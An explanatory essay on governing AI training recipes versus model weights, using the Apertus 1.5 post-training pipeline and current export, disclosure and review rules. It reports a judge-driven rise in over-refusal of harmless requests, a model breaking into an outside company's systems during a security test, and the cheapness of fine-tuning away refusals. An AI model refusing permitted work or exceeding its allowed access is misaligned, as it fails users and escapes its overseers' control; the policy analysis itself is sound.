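# Should alignment training recipes be governed differently from model weights?

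## What a training recipe is and how it differs from model weights

A language model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and its training recipe is the method that produced those numbers. A developer can publish either or both. Arguments about open release usually focus on weights, because anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. But some methods for the later stages of training are now cheap enough that a small group can apply them to a model somebody else built, and researchers routinely publish such methods. Some people would control weights and leave methods open, others would also restrict certain methods, and others would apply the same test to every release of either kind. Choosing between these positions requires knowing fairly exactly what weights and recipes contain and what each costs to use.

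### Weights and the stages that produce them

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, or word fragment, that might come next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and an "8B" model has about eight billion weights. Training runs text through the model, measures how far its predictions were from the text that followed, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The quantity that training is meant to reduce is called the loss, and much of designing a training method is choosing what the loss should measure.

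Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a run over 15 trillion tokens on up to 4,096 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. A pretrained model writes fluently but makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training uses far less data to train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. Outsiders who download a model's weights can fine-tune them just as its developer can, including to train away its refusals.

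A recipe is information about how to carry out one of these stages. A complete recipe includes the algorithm, the data or instructions for making it, the settings (such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights), the order of the steps, and working code. Many publications give only part of this. A paper may describe an algorithm in a page of equations and leave readers to find data and settings by trial and error.

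Apertus 1.5 is a useful example because, unusually, nearly everything about it is public. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which announced the models on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). The technical report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026), followed in October and documents two sizes, 8B and 70B. The team released the weights, copies of the weights saved after individual post-training stages, the training code, the preference data, the instructions given to the judge models, and a written charter of values. Most developers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) release much less. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that these developers often disclose little about their training data beyond its size.

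### The Apertus 1.5 recipe

Version 1.5 started from the finished weights of version 1.0. Pretraining on about four trillion more tokens taught the 8B model to understand images and audio. An extension stage let it handle longer documents, and post-training followed.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on example conversations, and computes it only on the assistant's side of each one. The text part of the mixture has 3.7 million examples. About a quarter are mathematics and reasoning, another quarter are multilingual, and a fifth are code. Only about 16,000 show the assistant refusing a dangerous request. For problems with checkable answers, the team had a trial version of the model attempt each one eight times. If all eight attempts failed, the team attached a worked solution from a larger open-weight model, after checking the result; otherwise the example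 kept its plain answer. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and it makes the Apertus recipe partly dependent on other developers' weights. A further round of fine-tuning on long documents then restored most of the long-range recall lost in the first round.

Reinforcement learning replaces example answers with scores. The model generates several answers to a prompt, each answer is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In this stage, programs did the scoring. One compared mathematical answers with known results, another ran code against test cases and gave credit only if the code passed every test, and others checked whether an answer obeyed explicit constraints on its form. The pool held 349,300 prompts, and the 8B run generated about a million attempts. The model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows such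 constraints, rose from 80.2 to 85.8.

Many qualities can't be checked against an answer key, so the team used preference training for them. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Until then, developers had usually collected human comparisons between answers, trained a separate reward model to predict them, and run reinforcement learning against that model's scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers could optimize the same objective with a single loss computed directly on pairs of answers.

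For each of 242,688 prompts, the 8B model under training generated 12 answers. A judge, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, scored every answer for helpfulness on a scale of one to five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair, and the pair went into this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \quad (i = w \text{ or } l)$$

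- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
- $s_w$ and $s_l$ show, on a logarithmic scale, how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer compared with that copy.
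- $\beta$ sets how tightly training ties the model to that copy. It was 0.1 here.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

When training starts, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $s_w$ and $s_l$ are both 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other. The input to $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14, and the loss drops to 0.63. If someone then swaps the labels on the pair, the same weights give a loss of 0.76, and the next update pushes both probabilities in the opposite direction.

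The formula makes whichever response the judge labels $y_w$ more likely, whether that response is honest or flattering, cautious or reckless. The choice of prompts matters too, because the model gets no training on a value that no prompt involves.

The judge can also pass on preferences that its instructions don't include. The team's published helpfulness rubric covers correctness, relevance, useful detail and concision, but not harm. Yet the 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after supervised fine-tuning to 81.5% after alignment on the hard part of OR-Bench, which tests how often a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to the DPO stage. Some of the test's prompts do deserve refusal, which makes the final rate hard to interpret, but the large increase is still clear. The most likely explanation is that the judge rates cautious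 answers highly, at least on the roughly one-tenth of training prompts that concern safety, though the team did not isolate the cause.

### The charter stage

Only the released 8B model went through the last stage, which trains on the charter. Some of the charter's eleven articles would suit almost any assistant, such as those on refusing help with violence and separating fact from opinion. Others are recognisably Swiss, with the model expected to favour consensus over "winner-take-all outcomes" and prefer local and decentralized solutions.

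The method is self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO, and it needs no ranking of answers. The model first answers a prompt. The judge, again Qwen3.6-27B, receives the prompt, that one answer and the full charter, and generates one or two sentences of advice on how the answer could follow the charter better. A frozen copy of the model then receives the original prompt with the advice added, and computes how probable each token of the original answer is in the light of it. Tokens that fit the advice badly become less probable. Training moves the model, which gets the prompt without the advice, towards these revised probabilities. In symbols, with $f$ for the advice and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$, the loss is

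$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The charter affects the weights only through $f$. A developer with other values could paste a different document into the judge's instructions and leave the code alone, which is roughly what the Apertus team invites people to do: a deployer who dislikes a principle can see what to change and retrain.

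The team used 8,354 prompts on safety topics and 16 answers to each. It also tried having the Apertus model criticise its own answers instead of using Qwen as an outside judge. That version followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%, but scored about three percentage points lower in mathematics, so the team kept Qwen.

On the 70B model, the same stage at first damaged mathematical ability, and the team left it out of the release. The cause was a mismatch in tokenizer settings between two stages (the tokenizer cuts text into tokens). With that fixed, training was stable and the charter score rose by a modest 2.4%. Even with its own code and machines, the team did not get its recipe to transfer to a sibling model on the first try.

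### What it cost

The charter stage took two hours on 32 nodes of four GPUs each, or 256 GPU-hours. Continued pretraining of the same model took about 225,000 GPU-hours, nearly 900 times as much. Extending the model to long documents took roughly another 46,000, based on the logged running times. If the original pretraining processed its 15 trillion tokens at the same speed as continued pretraining processed its four trillion, it took a further 840,000 or so.

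The table converts these into dollars, assuming a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Real prices vary with the hardware and the contract, and the dollar figures scale in proportion to the price.

| Stage of the 8B model | GPU-hours | At $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining (estimate) | about 840,000 | $2.5 million |
| Continued pretraining | about 225,000 | $675,000 |
| Extension to long documents | about 46,000 | $138,000 |
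| Preference training (DPO) | under 1,200 | under $3,500 |
| Charter stage (SDPO) | 256 | $768 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fall between the two groups. The main fine-tuning run covered about 159 billion tokens, which would take roughly 9,000 GPU-hours at pretraining speed.

A group that starts from a suitable model can teach it a charter for less than the price of a good laptop, but the $768 covers only one run of a recipe that already works. Before that run, the Apertus team compared four sets of prompts, tried two sources of feedback, and repeatedly rewrote by hand the instructions for the judge and the frozen copy. The project as a whole was allocated nine million GPU-hours, of which the logged pretraining runs for both model sizes account for about two million. The gap is only a loose guide to how much compute the search took, because it also includes post-training,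 evaluation and idle time. Still, publishing a recipe mainly saves readers a good part of that search, rather than the computing cost of the final run.

### Two kinds of object

| | Model weights | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| What else a user needs | Hardware to run the model | A starting model, data or a way to generate it, often a judge model, GPUs, and people who can debug a training run |
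| How many models it applies to | One, plus whatever others derive from it | Many models of broadly similar design, usually after retuning |
| Whether the developer can withdraw it | Future downloads only; existing copies keep working | Hardly at all; deleting the code leaves the idea with everyone who read it |
| How fast it ages | A year or so, as better models appear | Years for an algorithm; settings and choice of judge age about as fast as weights |
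| How easily others could produce it independently | With difficulty: around a million GPU-hours even for a small model | Often easily for the core idea; less so for tested data and settings |

Model weights can be used almost on their own. One firm that tested the 70B Apertus model before release compressed it to 49 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a single 96-gigabyte GPU. A training recipe has to be applied to a model, and the quality of that model limits the result. Anyone with the full Apertus recipe and a supercomputer could produce weights much like the published ones, but the weights alone do not reveal the charter, data or judge used in training.

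An advantage of a recipe is that it can be applied to many models. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced SDPO and tested it on models from two other developers before the Apertus team adopted it. *MulFeRL* (2026), a paper about a different training method, compares that method with its own implementation of SDPO, which uses feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The trouble with the 70B Apertus shows that SDPO's usefulness depends on the model's skill, but not that the method is tied to one model.

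Model weights and training recipes are both hard to withdraw once released. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Apertus had been downloaded more than four million times. Its developers require anyone who downloads version 1.5 to accept a use policy, and they can send those users updates, but they cannot switch off a copy. A recipe is at least as hard to withdraw, since it also survives in people's memories and in other papers.

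Recipes and weights differ more clearly in how they age, provided one looks at each part of a recipe separately. The first Apertus models came out in September 2025 and had successors ten months later. The DPO loss dates from 2023, appears unchanged in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), and Apertus 1.5 still relied heavily on it. The Apertus team's settings will not last as long. They suit one starting model, and the next generation of judge models will probably replace Qwen3.6-27B.

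Different groups may develop similar recipes independently. Hübotter and colleagues published SDPO in January 2026, and a month later *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) presented a closely related method. Both use the model's behaviour after seeing a critique to teach it how to behave without one, but SDPO re-scores the original answer, while the later method trains on the revised answer. A month is little time to develop a follow-up, so the two groups probably reached the idea separately, though the dates alone can't settle that. Weights have no real counterpart to this, because others can train a model of similar ability but must pay for the training again. Whether they have already done so affects how much risk a release adds.

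### Alignment, capability and self-improvement

People who argue about publishing "training methods" often mean different things. An alignment recipe is meant to make a model follow stated values, instructions or limits, as the charter stage does. A capability recipe is meant to make a model better at mathematics, code, chemistry or another skill. The reinforcement learning stage, with its answer keys and test cases, is mostly a capability recipe. A self-improvement method has a model, or agents built on it, produce the data, feedback or code for its own further training. In the most automated cases, agents carry out a model's post-training with little human help.

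These terms describe purpose, and a single algorithm can serve more than one. Hübotter and colleagues built SDPO to raise test scores, using feedback such as error messages from failed programs or a correct solution the model had found on another attempt. On a set of competitive programming problems, an 8B model reached 48.8% with SDPO, against 41.2% with a strong standard method. On undergraduate chemistry questions, the same model went from 41.2% to 80.9% within five hours on one four-GPU node. The Apertus team turned this capability recipe into an alignment recipe by replacing the error messages with a charter and a judge.

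Alignment training can also improve a model's capabilities. DPO in Apertus 1.5 was labelled and intended as an alignment stage, but it raised the 8B model's mathematics scores by 4.1 points and its tool-use scores by 13.1. The discarded version of the charter stage, in which the model criticised its own answers, was arguably both an alignment recipe and a self-improvement method, although people still wrote the charter and chose the prompts.

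This makes the algorithm a poor basis for regulation, because a rule covering SDPO itself would treat the charter stage and the chemistry training identically. If the rule covered the whole package of algorithm, data, judge and instructions, regulators could distinguish the two at publication, but a reader could then switch from one use to the other just by changing the feedback.

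## What current release policies and rules cover

A release policy can cover a model's weights, access to a running model, the computing power used for training, or knowledge of how to train. Almost every government rule in force in December 2026 covers weights, access or computing power. Published training methods are largely exempt, because some laws expressly exclude public information and others were written with models in mind. Companies still keep many methods secret, mainly for commercial reasons.

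### Staged release, from GPT-2 onwards

The usual precedent for holding back a language model is GPT-2. When OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019, it published a paper describing how the model worked but released only the smallest of four sizes, with about 124 million weights. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released the version with 355 million weights in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November, while watching for misuse.

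OpenAI's research partners found that people rated text from the larger versions of GPT-2 as somewhat more credible, and that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). By November 2019, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. This is weak evidence about its staged release policy, since nobody knows what would have happened if it had released the full model in February.

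During the delay, OpenAI withheld the weights, data and code, but its paper described the model's design and how the company had gathered the training text. That was enough for Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, to publish their own model of the same size in August 2019, three months before the official release. They used cloud credits and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000.

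Developers of closed models now mostly stage access. A company may offer a model to selected partners first and later to any customer through an API, which lets customers' software send prompts and receive answers. It releases the weights last, if at all. Meta made its Muse Spark 1.1 model available through an API on 9 July 2026 and plans to release the weights of the next version, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The developer can reverse each step before the weights are released. Once they are released, it has lost control, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so testing has to happen beforehand. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned one for harmful work in biology and hacking to see how dangerous an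 outsider could make it.

### Model cards and use policies

Released weights may come with a model card, which describes the model's abilities, limits and risks, and an acceptable-use policy, which lists what users may not do with it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had some content specific to safety, but only 21.2% had a use policy.

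Many existing use policies would be hard to enforce. Of the 500 models, 61.4% came with permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let anyone use and modify the work for any purpose. A list of forbidden uses posted beside such a licence conflicts with it. Chae and colleagues also note that US courts have been sceptical of terms that a user never saw or accepted. The Apertus team addresses consent by requiring users to accept a policy before downloading, but it cannot monitor what they do afterwards.

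Both documents apply to weights. A card could also disclose part of a recipe, but few do so in a standard way. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely list which other models supplied the synthetic data, preferences or feedback for training, so someone who downloads a model usually can't tell whose judgement shaped its refusals. Apertus 1.5, with its named judge, is an exception. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" with a section on where a model's alignment came from, which would make disclosing part of the alignment recipe a normal condition of releasing weights.

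Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Most developers who publish anything publish the weights and keep the training recipe private. People who want to control weights and leave methods open are therefore asking for nearly the reverse of current practice.

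### How laboratories protect their methods

The largest developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. The security commitments in these frameworks are mostly about weights. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, required strong protection against weight theft once a model could really help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined its security levels by how hard it would be to steal the weights.

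Both companies, along with OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, listed the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to watch for. A rule on methods would fit there, because a working self-improvement method might be worth as much to a rival as the model it produced. However, the planned response was again to secure and test the model. None of these frameworks set criteria for whether the company's researchers could publish a training method.

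Other parts of these companies decide which papers to publish. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, but that it intended to share safety research. This is one of the few policies that restrict knowledge for a stated safety reason. It requires sorting research by purpose, which is awkward for a method like SDPO that has been used for both capabilities and safety.

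Google DeepMind seems to have restricted publication for competitive reasons. Heikkilä and Morris reported in the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that the company had made its vetting of papers stricter. Seven current and former research scientists described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a need to persuade several members of staff before publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The embargo, as described, would delay both strong capability recipes and strong alignment recipes, since either might help a competitor.

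Secrecy about methods has since spread to what customers can learn from a running model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October 2026 after reporting industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. One of them stops users from editing the conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning step by step. This safeguard restricts access to the model, but its purpose is to keep other developers from using that reasoning as training data in their own recipes.

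### American export rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, the main US law on sending technology abroad. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a deemed export. A training recipe is information, so the regulations could cover one in principle.

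Section 734.7 of the US Export Administration Regulations excludes unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a journal, at a conference or on a website. If BIS put a post-training method on its control list, a company might need a licence to email its private notes on the method to a lab abroad, but not to read a published paper explaining it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links the exclusion to constitutional protection for free access to information. The exclusion also makes downloadable weights hard to control, since anyone can get them.

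With a rule of 13 January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control exports of advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No licence would have been needed if the recipient was from one of 18 allied and partner countries and stored the weights securely. BIS would normally have refused licences to send weights to companies based elsewhere.

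King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes two exclusions from the rule. Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size, though no known open model had then passed the threshold. A closed model was also exempt if it was less powerful than the best open one. This second exclusion is an early legal version of marginal risk, the idea that a release matters only for what it adds to what people can already do. Each stronger open release would have raised the cutoff for controlling closed weights. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

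Thirteen months later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used the same regulations to order Anthropic, by private letter, to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, wherever they were. The reported worry was a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that foreign-born staff make up as much as 70% of technical employees at leading US labs, so a ban of this kind shuts many engineers out of their own company's best model.

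The legal basis was weak. Users of a hosted model receive answers to their prompts, but not the model's weights, design or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release, and its rules have treated cloud computing as a service. Commerce could reply that access is equivalent to a release because a rival model can be trained on enough answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed export rules expressly exclude finished programs, even though people can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code.

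That seems to be the right reading of the existing rules, though it doesn't make the worry about distillation unreasonable. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which a single model answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This would bring the rules much closer to controlling knowledge itself, but the June letter named whole models and did not rely on particular answers.

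Anthropic restored access on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. The episode ended before a court could decide whether access counts as an export. It also showed the limits of controlling access alone, since the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model with downloadable weights under an MIT licence the day after the order.

The latest American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, applies to computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule does not stop those companies from reading a recipe, but it could limit the size of the training runs they carry out on rented American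 chips. That limit matters more for pretraining than for a stage as small as the Apertus charter stage.

### American model reviews

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 creating a voluntary review of powerful models before their release. Officials showed the finished framework to leading companies on 4 August but had still not published it in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Outsiders know about it from people who were briefed. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), a developer can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and the review covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. Nolan's source added that the government had not clearly defined either condition.

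The White House AI review apparently exempts open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese state news report based on American press accounts, adds that officials might review an exempt model later if its abilities jumped.

It is unclear whom the exemption helps. Companies that publish weights avoid a delay of up to a month, but some of them told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely missing from the preview.

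MacCarthy argues that testing should include open models because publishing a model's weights does not make its ordinary use any safer. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, broke into an outside company's systems during a security test after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access. MacCarthy argues that it would be odd to test that model but skip its successor because Meta plans to publish the successor's weights.

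Before release, reviewers could test what an open model can do with its refusals removed. This would mostly answer the objection that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out their safeguards within minutes. Officials would learn little about how criminals might use a model from a review that measured only how well it refuses. MacCarthy points out that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation, which is true but only partly answers the objection.

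MacCarthy answers another objection, that nobody could enforce a ban on a model that failed, by pointing to Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, which US law can reach. Enforcement through them would probably work better for very large models than for a model like the 70B Apertus, which runs on a single GPU once compressed. Recipes don't need these companies for distribution, since the core of one may fit on a page.

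Chinese open models are the harder political question. The US government considered banning them during the summer and decided against it, and as of mid-October it had not put their developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American firms already use Chinese open models widely, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in how those models behave. The headings of its recommendations include building an American alternative, tracking which models are in use and penalising "illicit extraction", its term for distillation. These recommendations are mostly about weights and access. The one on distillation comes closest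 to regulating methods, but it would penalise people for extracting capabilities from American models, not for publishing a general distillation recipe.

### Disclosure duties in Europe and California

European law requires developers to reveal some of their methods, at least to officials. The EU AI Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under Article 53, a developer that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI requires that documentation to cover a good part of a recipe, including the training methods and techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model was designed to optimise, and where the data came from. The public gets much less, mainly a summary of the training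 content.

Open-source models are exempt from the EU AI Act's technical documentation requirements. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The developer need not disclose its training method, but must still publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. A developer can therefore qualify without describing its post-training recipe to anyone, including the AI Office, even though the exemption is meant to reward openness.

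The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate for training is six operations per weight per token, which gives about 6 × 10²⁴ for the original pretraining of the 70B Apertus, below that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Their documentation must describe any adaptations of the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. The withdrawn American rule had a similar exemption.

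The rules on modifying someone else's model matter most for recipes that need little compute. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The 8B Apertus took roughly 1.1 million GPU-hours to train, so its threshold is about 370,000. The charter stage used 256, about 1,400 times less. Someone could completely change that model's values, or remove its refusals, and stay far below the threshold.

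California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and makes no exception for open weights. These developers must publish a short report with each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. Neither document has to explain how the developer trained the model, and developers may remove trade secrets if they state what kind of information they removed and why.

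The threshold counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so it is somewhat unclear whether a small group that fine-tunes another company's very large open model would become a frontier developer. New York has a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

California's AB 2013 comes closer to covering training recipes. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI offered to the public in the state to post a summary of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data. The law has no size threshold and also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, for instance by fine-tuning it. A group that retrained Apertus on its own charter and offered the result to Californians might therefore have to describe its prompts and synthetic feedback, even though EU law would impose no new duties on it.

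Developers have resisted this kind of disclosure. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. The EU tries to avoid the same conflict by having developers give detailed descriptions of their methods to officials, who must keep them confidential. This helps regulators, but outside researchers can't check the descriptions or build on them.

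### China's rules on technology leaving the country

Inside China, the rules mainly cover public access to models. A company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that developers had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025. Neither requirement specifically covers publishing weights or papers.

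China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Because the catalogue lists technologies, it can cover know-how as well as products. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the version now in force, whose last revision added battery manufacturing. A draft of 16 October 2026 would add 40 entries, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

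Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua on the commerce ministry's explanation of revisions to China's catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export. AI-driven generation of malicious code would be on the prohibited list, and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities on the restricted one. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as exporting it, but offering it to foreigners through an API, an app or a website would not.

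The ministry also wants to protect open release. Companies that open-source restricted AI technology would get a nearly automatic licence, and technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would fall outside the controls. Publication thus ends control in China much as it does in the United States, but a Chinese developer would need to report a restricted technology before open-sourcing it, however quick the approval. The nearly automatic licence presumably would not cover anything on the prohibited list. The ministry's explanation leaves unclear whether a first paper on a restricted method would also need a licence.

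The ministry introduced a temporary registration requirement along with the draft. By 22 October the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models for well over a year by then, so registration changed little for models already released, but it does give Beijing a checkpoint for future ones.

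If the draft becomes final, it could conflict with European law. A Chinese company offering a systemic-risk model in the EU would have to describe its training methods to the AI Office on request. If some of those methods were restricted and unpublished, sending that description to Brussels might count as an export that needs a Chinese licence. Publishing the methods would avoid the conflict, but the company may have commercial reasons not to.

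### The policies compared

The table lists what each policy applies to and how it affects a training recipe.

| Policy | Status in December 2026 | Applies to | Effect on a training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 staged release | Ended November 2019 | Weights, data, training code | Left the published description free |
| Staged access to closed models | Common | Access | None |
| Model cards | Nearly universal | Weights | May disclose part of it; few do |
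| Acceptable-use policies | On about a fifth of leading open models | Weights | None |
| Frontier safety frameworks (2025 versions) | Developers revise them often | Mainly weights and access | None on publication |
| Laboratory vetting of papers | Internal practice | Knowledge | Can delay or stop publication |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Withdrawn May 2025 | Closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | None |
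| US exclusion for published information (section 734.7) | In force | Published knowledge and software | Exempts it once public |
| Commerce directive of June 2026 | Reversed after 18 days | Access | None |
| US model reviews | Voluntary; text secret | Closed models before release | None known |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | In force | Computing power | Limits where some readers can run it at scale |
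| EU AI Act | In force | Weights and access, with computing thresholds | Some developers must describe it to officials |
| California SB 53 | In force | Models above 10²⁶ operations, open or closed | None |
| California AB 2013 | In force; xAI sued in 2025 | Public access | Developers must summarise the data |
| Chinese model filing | In force | Public access | None specific to publication |
| Chinese export catalogue, AI additions | Draft, with temporary registration | Technology, including weights and unpublished know-how | Exempt once public; a first release may need registration |

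## The case for controlling weights and leaving methods open

People who take this view would have a government or developer decide carefully who may hold the weights of a very capable model, and would leave training methods alone. The view rests on four premises:

- Capable weights are expensive to make, but anyone who has them can use them almost at once.
- A recipe is of little use without a strong model, computing power and skill.
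- Nobody can take back released weights.
- Public methods let outsiders test, reproduce and improve safety work.

Few writers hold all four. Some of the best-known arguments for controlling weights come from people who would also keep some training code private, while people who also value open weights make some of the best arguments for open methods. Anyone arguing for controlled weights and open methods therefore has to draw on writers who would reject part of that conclusion.

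### Weights carry the expensive part

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights. Anyone could then run it on two rented GPUs for about $4 an hour. At that price, even the lower figure would pay for 48 years of continuous use. Missing software is a small obstacle, since a programmer or a chatbot can write the code that runs the model. Some misuse would also need very little running time, because an attacker may need to find only one critical vulnerability.

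CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise warns that hostile states and other malicious groups can use open models without the resources needed to build them. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes, however, that users still need computing infrastructure to run the models. The largest models require a cluster of GPUs, but renting a cluster for a week costs far less than training such a model.

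### A recipe needs a model to work on

Seger and colleagues also listed what each part of a release allows people to do. The loss function alone, for example, mainly helps people understand how to train something similar. A group with the complete training code could in principle produce its own weights, but in 2023 Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier model at $10 million to $100 million and cited projections of $1 billion or more.

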